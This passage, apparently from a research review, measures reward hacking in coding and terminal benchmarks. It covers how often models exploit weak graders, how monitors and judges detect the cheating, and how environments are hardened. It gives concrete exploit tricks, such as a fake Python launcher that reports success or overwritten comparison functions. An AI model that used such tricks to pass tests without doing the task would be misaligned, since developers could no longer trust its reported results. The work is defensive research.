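Even if the 53% figure miscounts those attacks, it may be too low for a current attacker. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave three models three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks before making any repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each passing attempt was an exploit. The table gives the share of tasks that each attacker broke at least once.

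| Attacker | Task instruction only | With hints about eight known tricks | With the grader's source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% | 100% |

The eight tricks tamper with programs the grader relies on. For instance, an attacker can replace the Python launcher with a program that reports success without running the tests. Hints about these tricks helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker also needs the skill to turn a known trick into a working exploit.

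The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose an attacker breaks task $i$ with probability $p_i$ in a single attempt, and its attempts are independent. With $k$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks, the share of tasks it breaks is on average

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Each $p_i$ depends on the tests, the attacker, what the attacker can see and what the auditors count as an exploit. If an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking a task on each attempt, it has a 3% chance of breaking it within three attempts and a 47% chance within 64. A small audit would usually miss the loophole, while a training run with 64 attempts per task might well find it. This comparison assumes that the model being trained tries the exploit as often as the attacker does. At the start of training it probably doesn't, because nobody has told it to cheat.

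Attackers also differ in how often they follow the instruction to cheat. In the second round that Bercovich and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 may have been reluctant to cheat or may have found honest solutions easier. Either way, its honest solutions don't show whether an exploit would have worked.

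A task can also look sound because the attacker isn't good enough to pass it. In the first of Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5, the model got some patch past the tests on 32 of the 49 tasks, and it had a confirmed exploit on 28 of those. The 17 tasks it didn't pass may have strong tests, or they may have been too hard for Sonnet 5.5. A low exploit rate with one attacker is therefore weak evidence about the next model. Rajan recommends that anyone publishing a rate name the attacker and repeat the runs.

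### What the tests actually rewarded

A model that is trying to solve a task may never use a loophole that an attacker can find. Rajan therefore also checked three public collections of recorded attempts that model agents had made while working on the tasks normally. All the attempts had passed their tests.

| Collection | Attempts checked | Judged wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 | 6.9% |
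| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 | 2.3% |

The R2E-Gym attempts, like those from SWE-smith, had already been used to fine-tune a coding model. The third collection is a newer release from NVIDIA. In all three, a model made the final decision on whether a difference from the reference was a mistake.

The SWE-smith denominator leaves out the 7% of Rajan's extracted patches whose text matched the reference solution, so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded attempts is probably a little over 6%. A later pass over the rest of the collection supports this estimate, bringing the total to 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 attempts (6.5%). For the first 873 attempts, the share also depends on the reviewer. Two model reviews agreed on 56 wrong fixes (6.4%), and at least one of them objected to 92 (10.5%).

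Some of the wrong fixes look like cheating, such as a patch with a special case for the exact path that the test checks. Others are just bad repairs. One SWE-smith patch removed a login system's requirement for an encrypted connection, and another loaded only 400 of a program's 589 language modules. An R2E-Gym patch sent a cookie to every subdomain even when the user had turned that off.

Seven of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests cover only unrelated changes that the original programmers made alongside the fix, so a patch could ignore the bug report and still earn full reward. The 2.3% rate is a lower bound because Rajan left eight disputed patches unreviewed. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

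These rates count attempts and the attack rates count tasks, so the difference between 6.9% and 57.8% doesn't measure the share of loopholes that go unused in training. A loophole used in one attempt in fifty would barely show up in a collection with one attempt per task. The collections are also fixed, so they can't show an exploit spreading during training.

Public leaderboard results show that the best models currently seldom get credit for wrong patches on DeepSWE 1.1. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, Rajan confirmed 4 of 142 as wrong, on tasks picked mostly because their tests check few of the requirements.

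### Tests that reject correct work

The best-known figures on false rejections come from OpenAI, which in 2026 audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan points out that the attacks measure the opposite error, in which tests accept incorrect solutions.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that OpenAI reviewed, a selection of often-failed tasks. A grader that rejects correct work makes a task look hard, so this selection will contain unusually many such graders. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would still have graders that reject correct work.

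OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken, counting both tests that check too little and tests that are too strict. Engineers, not models, did the final review in that audit. The maintainers later fixed or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI had called broken, presumably because they also made changes that OpenAI wouldn't have considered necessary.

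Loopholes and false rejections are both common in SWE-bench Verified, but the two rates can't be added. Some tasks probably have both faults, as the `dedupe` example does, and one audit covered tasks from two projects while the other covered tasks that models tend to fail.

### Why an average would mean little

The published rates also differ in whether they count flaws or tasks. Rajan cites the 219 flaws that Wang and colleagues' BenchJack found in ten benchmarks. A single flaw can inflate a rate that counts tasks. In KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors, the basic tasks share one grader, which measures speed with a timer that the submitted program can replace. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol broke all 53 of the KernelBench tasks they tried. Counting these as 53 separate findings would give one weak grader more weight in an average than the whole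 SWE-bench Verified sample.

How auditors confirm a fault can matter more than how they find it. TestJack, another audit system that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts by writing extra tests that the reference solution passes and the attempt fails. Rajan's figure for leaderboard patches on the same benchmark is 0.9%, or 12 of 1,344. Of those patches, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instruction. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review kept 12. The two audits also covered different models and attempts, but the confirmation rule could account for most of the gap.

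Selection can distort a rate in the same way. Claude Opus 5 broke 154 of the 155 SETA tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested before repairs, but all 155 came from the list of tasks that earlier attackers had broken. The result shows that a newer model can easily find the loopholes again, but it doesn't measure how common they are in SETA.

A rate is most useful to a developer for comparing sets of environments within one audit, with the same attacker, number of attempts and confirmation rule. Rajan's one-shot attacks with Sonnet 5.5 nearly meet these conditions. The results suggest that the tests in DeepSWE 1.1 are harder to cheat than those in SWE-bench Pro V2, although the 35 undecided tasks make the size of the difference uncertain.

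### Environments that models wrote

Most of these figures are for environments that people wrote at least in part. SWE-bench Verified uses real fixes from open-source projects, and Zhong and colleagues describe the graders in such benchmarks as typically hand-written. SWE-smith takes its code from existing projects, but a model wrote the bug reports. R2E-Gym builds its tasks procedurally around real software changes.

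SETA is the clearest case of a fully auto-generated collection in these audits. Bercovich and colleagues list 241 of its 1,376 tasks (17.5%) as broken. That is close to the rates for the original Terminal-Bench (15.5%) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (15.7%), and below the 24.0% for Terminal-Bench-Pro, so SETA's generated tasks were not obviously easier to cheat.

One SETA task requires the model to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Attackers found three ways to bypass it, and blocking one would leave the other two open. They could install empty packages with the right names, start a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replace the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines.

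The 17.5% comes from a single collection, and newer models are stronger attackers than the ones that produced it. Nobody in these audits attacked the other 1,135 SETA tasks with a model as strong as Opus 5, which broke most of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks using only the instruction. The attacks also couldn't measure how many SETA graders reject correct work. That may be the larger problem with generated environments, since the model-written graders that Yin and colleagues tested often rejected valid solutions. But those graders were unfiltered, and published collections have usually had some filtering, so their error rates can't be used to estimate SETA's.

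## How can anyone tell whether the reviewer is right?

A reviewer can flag a sound environment or pass a faulty one, and a low rate of one error says little about the other. Take an invented example with 1,000 environments, of which 100 are faulty. The reviewer flags 80 of the faulty ones and 90 of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
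| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of environments that are faulty, here 10%. *Recall* is the share of faulty environments that the reviewer flags, here 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged environments that are faulty, here 80 out of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms. The reviewer also passed 830 environments, of which 20 are faulty.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% in this example, slightly below the 90% that a reviewer would score by passing every environment without looking.

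Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If $r$ is recall, $b$ is the base rate and $f$ is the share of sound environments that the reviewer wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In the example, $f$ is 10%. The same reviewer's precision would drop to 7% if 1% of the environments were faulty, and rise to 89% if half were. Some of the test collections below contain about as many bad cases as good ones, so a reviewer's precision is higher on them than it would be on a training set with few faults.

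Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which environments are faulty. Researchers have tried to find out by running code, building tasks where they can recognise cheating, asking a second model, asking people, and looking at how other models score.

### Running the code

Rajan compared a model's verdicts with what happened when the code ran. In part of the study, a model wrote extra tests to close loopholes in SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model judge then read each test and decided whether it would block a particular exploit. Rajan later ran the tests on the reference solution and the exploit. A useful test has to pass on the reference and fail on the exploit.

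Over four runs of the system, the judge claimed 92 times that a test would block an exploit:

| Result of running the test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Passes on the reference, fails on the exploit (the judge was right) | 31 |
| Fails on the reference | 14 |
| Passes on both, so it blocks nothing | 16 |
| Undecided | 31 |

The judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases that execution could decide (51%, 95% confidence interval 39–63%). In the undecided cases, the test didn't fit into the project's test file or crashed on the reference, or the exploit no longer applied to the code. Even if the judge had been right in all of these cases, its precision would have been only 67%.

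Some of the errors were simple. One test the judge endorsed expected `escape` to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, which is the opposite of what the function does. Tests that block no exploits can be harder to spot by reading. For the `dedupe` example, a model might propose to check the order with `dedupe([1, 2, 2, 3]) == (1, 2, 3)`, but the input is already sorted, so the exploit that sorts its output also passes.

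Three runs discarded tests that failed on the reference before the judge saw them, which removed the first kind of error. In those runs, the judge's precision was 62% (26 of 42), and every remaining error that execution could identify was a test that passed on both programs.

The errors matter more when several verdicts all have to be right. A task counts as repaired only if the new tests block all of its exploits. In the run without the filter, the judge's verdicts implied that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. This part of the study used Claude Sonnet 4. A current model might judge better, but a developer would still have to run the tests to find out.

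An attacker's claim to have found an exploit needs the same check. Of the 91 patches that passed when Rajan's attacker couldn't see the reference, 28 (31%) were the correct fix, so counting every pass as an exploit would have given a precision of at most 69%. In R2E-Gym, five of the eight supposed exploits were also the correct fix, judging by the attacker's descriptions.

Running the code can also give misleading results if the scripts around it are faulty. Rajan found two such errors in the study's own code. The repair system looked up each exploit by its position in a results file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it tried to block in three of the runs were not the confirmed ones. Another script applied whatever parts of a patch fitted the code, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither problem produced an error message. The final figures come from a version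 that stops if a patch doesn't apply in full.

Even with sound scripts, an execution check can only compare a program or test with the chosen standard. If a new `dedupe` test required a list, which is the more natural reading of the instruction, the reference solution would fail it, and the filter would discard the test because it treats the reference as correct.

### Tasks where researchers can recognise cheating

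*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. In one version, a test might expect 3 where the instructions imply 2. In another, a test requires two incompatible results. The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions and report faulty tests, so any attempt that passes has broken the rules.

A model wrote the contradictions. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked each one by running the original solution and an empty patch, both of which should fail. They then removed 8.8% of the single changed values and 3.4% of the incompatible pairs. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, because it has no standard solutions.

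The researchers then gave the records of successful attempts to two model monitors. On the contest problems, the monitors recognised 86 to 89% of the cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, where agents work in large projects with many files, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 42 to 50% and Claude Opus 4 recognised 57 to 65%. These figures measure recall, since all 2,371 SWE-bench attempts had passed an impossible test and so must have cheated.

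In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop a database module from using outdated option names. The agent made its code prefer an outdated name because the altered test expected it, and described this as "backward compatibility". Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

ImpossibleBench can't measure precision in the same way. It also ran the monitors on 2,300 passing attempts at ordinary SWE-bench tasks. When the researchers read some of the flagged attempts, most turned out to be cheating, so the flag rate on ordinary tasks gives only an upper limit on the rate of false alarms.

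People can also disagree about what counts as cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) write in *EvilGenie* that correcting a wrong test is arguably desirable, even if the prompt forbids it. Their benchmark gives agents 154 hard but mostly solvable contest problems and lets them edit the test files, so cheating is easy but usually unnecessary. They compared three ways to detect cheating.

Hidden tests alone were a poor way to identify reward hacking. Across three coding agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacking, three used shortcuts that work only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some shortcuts also passed all the hidden tests. Changes to the test files were also an unreliable sign of reward hacking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes deleted the test script after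 its correct solutions had passed, apparently to tidy up.

GPT-5 did better as a judge. Among 308 submissions with 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, it wrongly flagged three submissions and missed two cases. Four of these five errors came from the nine problems whose tests were too strict or wrong. On the other problems, it wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known cases.

The EvilGenie researchers manually reviewed only 27 problems, nearly all because some detector had flagged a submission, and spot-checked the rest. A cheat that fooled every detector would probably count as honest work. EvilGenie therefore measures a detector's precision better than its recall.

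Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's monitoring missed 16.7% of reward hacking cases, the same share as in EvilGenie, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts, compared with 1% in EvilGenie. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts. At that base rate, METR's monitoring would produce 15 correct flags and about 35 false ones, so only around 30% of the flags would be right.

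Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, avoid the need for a judge by making the right answer easy to compute. A model receives several numbers and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It works with two files, one containing the problem and the other the test, and it can edit both. A separate program, hidden from the model, checks the answer against the original numbers. If $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 when the editable test passes and $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 when the arithmetic is right, then an attempt is reward hacking exactly when

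$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

When the researchers applied this rule to 15,599 passing solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% were reward hacking, although nobody had asked the model to cheat. The labels are exact, but the cheating is also unusually easy to find. It always involves editing a file, so a simple comparison with the original files would catch it. (Rajan also cites CATCH, another controllable testbed for reward hacking in coding.)

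### Why scores on one collection may not carry over

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six models as detectors on six of the datasets, including Countdown-Code. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random case of reward hacking higher than a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

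The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and correctly classified 93% of cases. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of honest responses. It correctly classified only 58% of the cases involving changes to reward code, compared with 98 to 100% for the four stronger models that completed the whole test.

Those four models' accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on two datasets of long attempts with many tool calls than on the other datasets, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in their tasks and labelling methods, so the length of the attempts may not be the only cause. Still, ImpossibleBench shows a similar drop from short contest problems to large software projects. The longer attempts are more like agentic training tasks than the shorter ones are.

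AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would get. RH-Detect also takes its labels from the original datasets. Some of those labels came from model judges rather than from people or exact rules, so a detector can lose points for disagreeing with another model's mistake.

The line between cheating and bad work is also hard to draw. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, one of the two datasets of long attempts. Its researchers read 34 attempts for each detector and found that models often treated solutions that avoided the task as merely poor engineering, even with a more explicit prompt. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs under a strict definition of reward hacking and 25.3% when shortcuts counted too.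 The distinction matters less for a reviewer of environments, because a grader shouldn't reward either.

A detector can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. To guard against this, HackBench, part of *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), numbers the commands in each attempt, requires the detector to list the ones used to cheat, and compares that list with audited labels for individual commands. A working exploit serves a similar purpose for reviewers of environments because it shows exactly which check fails.

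Except for the changes to the tests in ImpossibleBench, the faults in these benchmarks are obvious once an agent has exploited them. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model recognises cheating in an attempt, not whether it finds the loophole beforehand.

### Asking a second model

When Rajan's reviewers judged whether differences from the reference in SWE-smith patches were real mistakes, two model reviews agreed on 79% of the patches. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

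$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each calls a patch wrong. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In Rajan's case kappa was 0.58, which implies that the reviewers would have agreed on about half the patches by chance.

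Agreement between the two reviewers is a useful measure of how much the result depends on the choice of reviewer, but it doesn't show that either was right. Both reviewers were Claude models, and no person labelled the patches. If both had misunderstood the same kind of bug, their agreement would have been higher.

The check of DeepSWE leaderboard patches shows that even agreement between reviewers may be weak evidence of a mistake. Of the 47 patches that both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 called wrong, the stricter review confirmed 12, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. If the stricter review was right, between 26% and 57% of the joint verdicts were correct, depending on how many of the undecided patches were wrong. The stricter review could also be wrong, although each of the 12 confirmed patches fails a test that the reference passes.

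The high attack rates that Zeng and colleagues report have a related weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own attacks as well as those of the other models. Running each passing attempt against a corrected grader would give stronger evidence, as long as the corrected grader still accepts legitimate solutions.

### Asking people

A person can judge whether a patch's difference from the reference matters, which execution can't determine. A person read the 25 patches that had passed the tests in Rajan's original audit of SWE-bench Verified. Of the 18 that behaved differently from the reference, the reader considered 11 genuine hacks and 7 borderline. One borderline patch handled the empty list mentioned in the bug report but not other kinds of empty input. Counting only the genuine hacks lowers the share of broken tasks from 22.4% to 16.3%.

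Nobody did the same for the 179 patches by Claude Sonnet 5.5 that behaved differently from the reference, so the 57.8% rate for that attacker could include patches that a programmer would accept. Partly for this reason, Rajan also reports the stricter rate of 21.8%.

Human labels can also show whether a cheaper model reviewer is good enough. Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano to look for hard-coded answers in two sets of programming problems, and its agreement with human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. That seems better than the same model's performance in RH-Detect, but the task was easier because the model could see both the visible and hidden tests and only had to recognise a narrow kind of cheating. A reviewer should therefore be tested against human labels from the kind of environment it will review.

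The main obstacle to having people check every environment is time. Engineers spent 404 hours checking and fixing SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes a task. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. People also make mistakes, such as dismissing correct flags. It is more realistic to have them check a sample and use the results to estimate the reviewer's error rates.

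### Checking against a leaderboard

The first version of Rajan's study used another check that needs no labels. If weak tests let wrong solutions through, models should pass the tasks flagged as hackable more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the average pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. The gap was in the expected direction for 123 submissions, and the reported probability of such a result by chance was below one in a million.

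This evidence was much weaker than the large number of submissions made it look, because all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks were slightly easier than their ratings suggested, nearly every model would do better on them, and adding more models wouldn't remove the error. When Rajan later flagged tasks at random, the gap was at least as large as the original in 8% of the draws.

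Models passed the tasks flagged by the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5.5, more often than the others, but this seems to be mostly because tasks that Sonnet 5.5 can pass are easier for other models too. The pass rate was 28.6 points higher on its 28 flagged tasks, and random flags produced a gap of that size in at most one of 2,000 draws. But all 28 were among the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all, and flagging all 32 gave almost the same gap, 27.1 points.

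To separate the two explanations, Rajan compared the 28 tasks with random selections that contained the same number of tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass. Random selections did at least as well in 9% of the draws. Combining all three runs of the attacker gave somewhat stronger evidence. The corresponding figure was 1.4% for tasks that the attacker broke at least twice. Weak tests probably raise pass rates a little, but this result can't validate an audit, because it would be almost the same if many of the flags were wrong.

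### What the first version got wrong

The leaderboard gap was one of three results in the study that changed after Rajan added execution checks:

| Result | First version | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks among 49 | 14 (28.6%) | 11 (22.4%) |
| Repaired tasks | 9 of 11 | 2 of the 8 that were really hackable |
| Leaderboard gap for the flagged tasks | 14.1 points | 7.6 points |

The errors were connected. The first version counted any attack that passed the tests as an exploit, but on three of the tasks the only attacks that passed were copies of the correct fix. Those tasks then went into the repair stage, where the judge credited the system with fixing faults that didn't exist. Including them also widened the leaderboard gap, which seemed to confirm the original flags. The first version also ran its new tests only on the reference solution and not on the exploits they were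 meant to block.

The leaderboard gap fell because the three false positives were removed. The overwritten exploit file also affected the count of two repairs, because it made the system try to block the wrong patches. That count therefore doesn't measure how well the repair method would work without the bug.

Papers can keep citing a result after it has been superseded. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) still cites the original rate, printed as 28.5% in the first version.

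### Measuring what everyone missed

All these methods are better at testing flags than at counting missed faults. To measure recall, a researcher has to know the total number of faults. Planting faults provides that number, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought of. Planted faults may also be unusually easy for a reviewer to find if a model from its own family wrote them.

For natural faults, the most direct method is to have experts examine a random sample of the environments the reviewer passed. In the invented example, 20 of the 830 passed environments are faulty. A sample of 100 would contain 2.4 of these on average, and examining it would take about 55 hours at 33 minutes per environment. If the experts found one fault, they would estimate about 8 missed faults in total and a recall of 91%. If they found four, they would estimate 33 missed faults and a recall of 71%. Both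 results are quite likely, and the sample has a 7% chance of containing no faults.

Comparing the findings of two reviewers takes less work and also gives an estimate of the total number of faults. Suppose there are 100 faults and each reviewer finds 80. If they miss faults independently, about 64 of their findings should be the same, and the estimated total is $80 \times 80 / 64 = 100$, which is correct. An accurate estimate would be most useful when the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, but then the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. With an overlap of 76, the estimate falls to about 84 faults, and each reviewer appears to have a recall of 95% instead of 80%.

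Arunkumar and colleagues show how an important error can go unnoticed when average results are good. They built artificial sets of rules that decide whether an AI agent may take an action. One set covers 124,416 possible situations, and a program can work out the correct decision and the reasons for it in each one. They then introduced known faults into the grader and measured the effect.

Removing one rule made the grader get 10.1% of all decisions wrong. But when it compared two explanations of different quality, it chose the worse one only 4.2% of the time, about as often as a grader with 5% random noise. The average error in its rewards was also similar to the noisy grader's. Only a comparison with the complete rules revealed the missing rule, and for most training environments nobody has a complete and correct set of rules to compare with.

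## Can a model repair the faults it finds?

A model can often repair a loophole, but many of its first attempts leave the exploit working or make the grader reject correct work. Running each repair before accepting it catches many of these mistakes. The simplest repair is a new test that the exploit fails. More thorough systems also move the grader, rewrite its code and attack the result again. Researchers call this *hardening*, which means changing an environment so that known and likely exploits stop working.

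### Adding a test

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, each aimed at one exploit. A script put each test into the project's own test file, applied the reference solution and ran the test. A test that failed this check, called a *reference gate*, would have rejected correct work, so the script discarded it and the model tried again.

Of the 111 tests the gate checked, 40 passed on the reference solution, 65 failed, and 6 crashed or didn't run. The failures made up 61.9% of the 105 tests with a clear result, and any grader that included one of these failing tests would have rejected its own reference solution. The gate let the 6 unclear tests through, and Rajan now recommends treating such tests as failures.

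Rajan examined six faulty tests from a run without the gate to find out what caused the faults. One passed the same argument to a function twice, which Python doesn't allow. Another could pass only if code that raises an error by design ran successfully. In two of the six cases, the supposed exploit was a copy of the correct fix, so no test could have blocked it and still passed on the reference. Some of the tests behind the 61.9% figure may have been impossible to write correctly for the same reason.

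Other models make similar mistakes. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of the model-written tests in its experiments failed, perhaps mainly because they expected the wrong result. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a current one might do better.

One way to avoid wrong expected results is to have the model choose only the inputs, then run the reference on them to get the results. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tried this on 32 tasks whose graders had only two or three test cases each. Qwen3-32B repaired 30 of them. For `dedupe`, the model might propose the input `[7, 7]`, and the reference would return `(7,)`. But any quirk of the reference then becomes part of the grader, including its tuple return type, which the task doesn't state.

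A reference gate can't detect this problem, because the reference passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a system for strengthening SWE-bench tests, therefore has a model look for tests that depend on details of the reference, such as the exact wording of an error message. The model loosens these tests, and the system runs them on the reference again. In the `dedupe` example, `dedupe([2, 1, 2]) == (2, 1)` and `list(dedupe([2, 1, 2])) == [2, 1]` both pass on the reference and block both exploits, but only the second accepts a list. Adding a test can't undo a false rejection by an existing one, though, so a program that returns a list would still fail the original type check and get no reward.

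A useful test must also fail on the exploit, and model judges often misjudge whether it does. Rajan's later repairs therefore count only if the test, when run, passes on the reference and fails on the wrong patch. Of the 324 wrong fixes among the SWE-smith training attempts, 290 (90%) now have such a test. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions.

Rajan's earlier count of two repaired tasks out of eight isn't comparable with the later results. A bug distorted the count, and a task counted as repaired only if the new tests blocked every confirmed exploit of it. In the later work, one test had to block only one patch, so a different exploit of the same loophole might still pass.

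Rajan also reports a working repair for every task that the one-shot attacks broke in the newer benchmarks, including all 23 in SWE-bench Pro V2. The counting rule guarantees this result, because an attack counted only if it failed a new test or corrected grader that the reference passed.

The results for leaderboard patches on DeepSWE 1.1 are more informative. Rajan ran the tests written for the 12 confirmed wrong patches on all 437 passing patches for the same eight tasks. The tests rejected those 12 and 19 others that nobody has reviewed. The 19 may be wrong, or the new tests may be rejecting correct patches.

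### The hacker-fixer loop

A task with several loopholes needs more than one repair, and a repair can introduce a new loophole. Zeng and colleagues address this with a *hacker-fixer loop*, in which one model agent attacks an environment, another repairs it, and the cycle repeats.

Before the loop starts, the system moves the grader out of the acting model's reach. It runs the reference solution in a temporary workspace, records which files change, and builds a list of outputs from those files. The grader then runs in a separate, clean workspace that receives only the files on the list. A model that tampers with Python in its own workspace gains nothing, because the grader uses a different copy. The first list usually includes the whole project folder. Before continuing, the system checks that a model can still solve the task when given the reference solution as a hint.

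Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. The hacker tries up to three times to earn the reward without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and the list of outputs but can't edit them. If it earns the reward, a model judge decides whether it cheated.
2. The fixer receives the exploit, the reference and several other legitimate solutions. It may change the workspace, the grader or the list of outputs, but not the instruction.
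3. A model reviews the patch. It rejects changes that hide the tests, weaken a check without replacing it, or demand more precision than the benchmark does.
4. The repaired grader scores a stored collection of legitimate solutions. All of them must pass.
5. A fresh solver, which sees only the instruction and the workspace, attempts the task. It must pass too, and its solution then joins the collection if the system can replay it.

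If a patch fails any of the three checks in steps 3 to 5, the fixer receives the reason and can try again. An accepted patch becomes the target of the next attack. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the hacker stops finding exploits.

One task is to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. At first, the system copied the whole project folder to the grader's workspace, so the hacker could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer changed this so that only the one file that needed changing was copied, and gave the grader protected tests. The hacker then disabled the library function that these tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the hacker overwrote that as well, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. Later repairs made sure that every test ran and that the submission's answers weren't made up.

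### Attack rates before and after hardening

Zeng and colleagues evaluated the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, hardened the tasks. Three stronger models then attacked the tasks and, separately, tried to solve them honestly, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. "Separated" means the grader had its own workspace but the loop hadn't started.

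| Model | Tasks | Legitimate solves | Attacks with the instruction only | Attacks with hints about known tricks | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| | Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| | Hardened | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 90.5% | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| | Separated | 91.2% | 19.9% | 3.9% | 89.9% |
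| | Hardened | 92.5% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.7% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| | Separated | 81.4% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 78.4% |
| | Hardened | 79.1% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 40.2% |

Hardening cut Opus 5's success rate at breaking the tasks from 69.9% to 12.1% when it saw only the instruction. The rate fell less, from 99.3% to 63.1%, when it could also read the grader's code, and Opus 5 still broke 71.6% of the hardened tasks at least once in three attempts. All three models solved the hardened tasks legitimately at rates within about two percentage points of the original.

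A model in training usually can't read the grader's code, so the 12.1% figure better reflects training conditions. But the 63.1% figure shows that many loopholes remain, and a more capable model, or one with more attempts, might find them without reading the code.

Separating the grader accounted for most of the improvement against the known tricks, which tamper with programs that the grader relies on. It also accounted for more than half of the drop in Opus 5's attacks when it had only the instruction. Against attackers that could read the grader, nearly all of the improvement came from the loop, but the loop still needed separation. When Zeng and colleagues ran it without separation, Opus 5 succeeded in 92.8% of attempts when given the grader's code and 82.0% when given the known tricks.

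GPT-5.6 Sol again judged which attacks counted. Hardening may remove the crude exploits first and leave those that look more like real solutions. If the judge then mistook more exploits for honest work, the repairs would look better than they are. The rate of legitimate solves depends only on the grader's reward, so it can include wrong solutions that passed by accident. A small drop in that rate may therefore partly reflect better grading.

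The 102 tasks are also a selected group, because Luna could both solve and exploit them. Tasks that Luna cannot solve may be harder for it to repair.

### One repair or many rounds

Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a single repair based on many attacks. The attacker had 45 attempts at each task with a separated grader, and the fixer saw up to 15 successful ones before writing one patch. The table gives Opus 5's success rates per attempt:

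| Repair | Legitimate solves | Attacks with the instruction only | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Single repair, with the three checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
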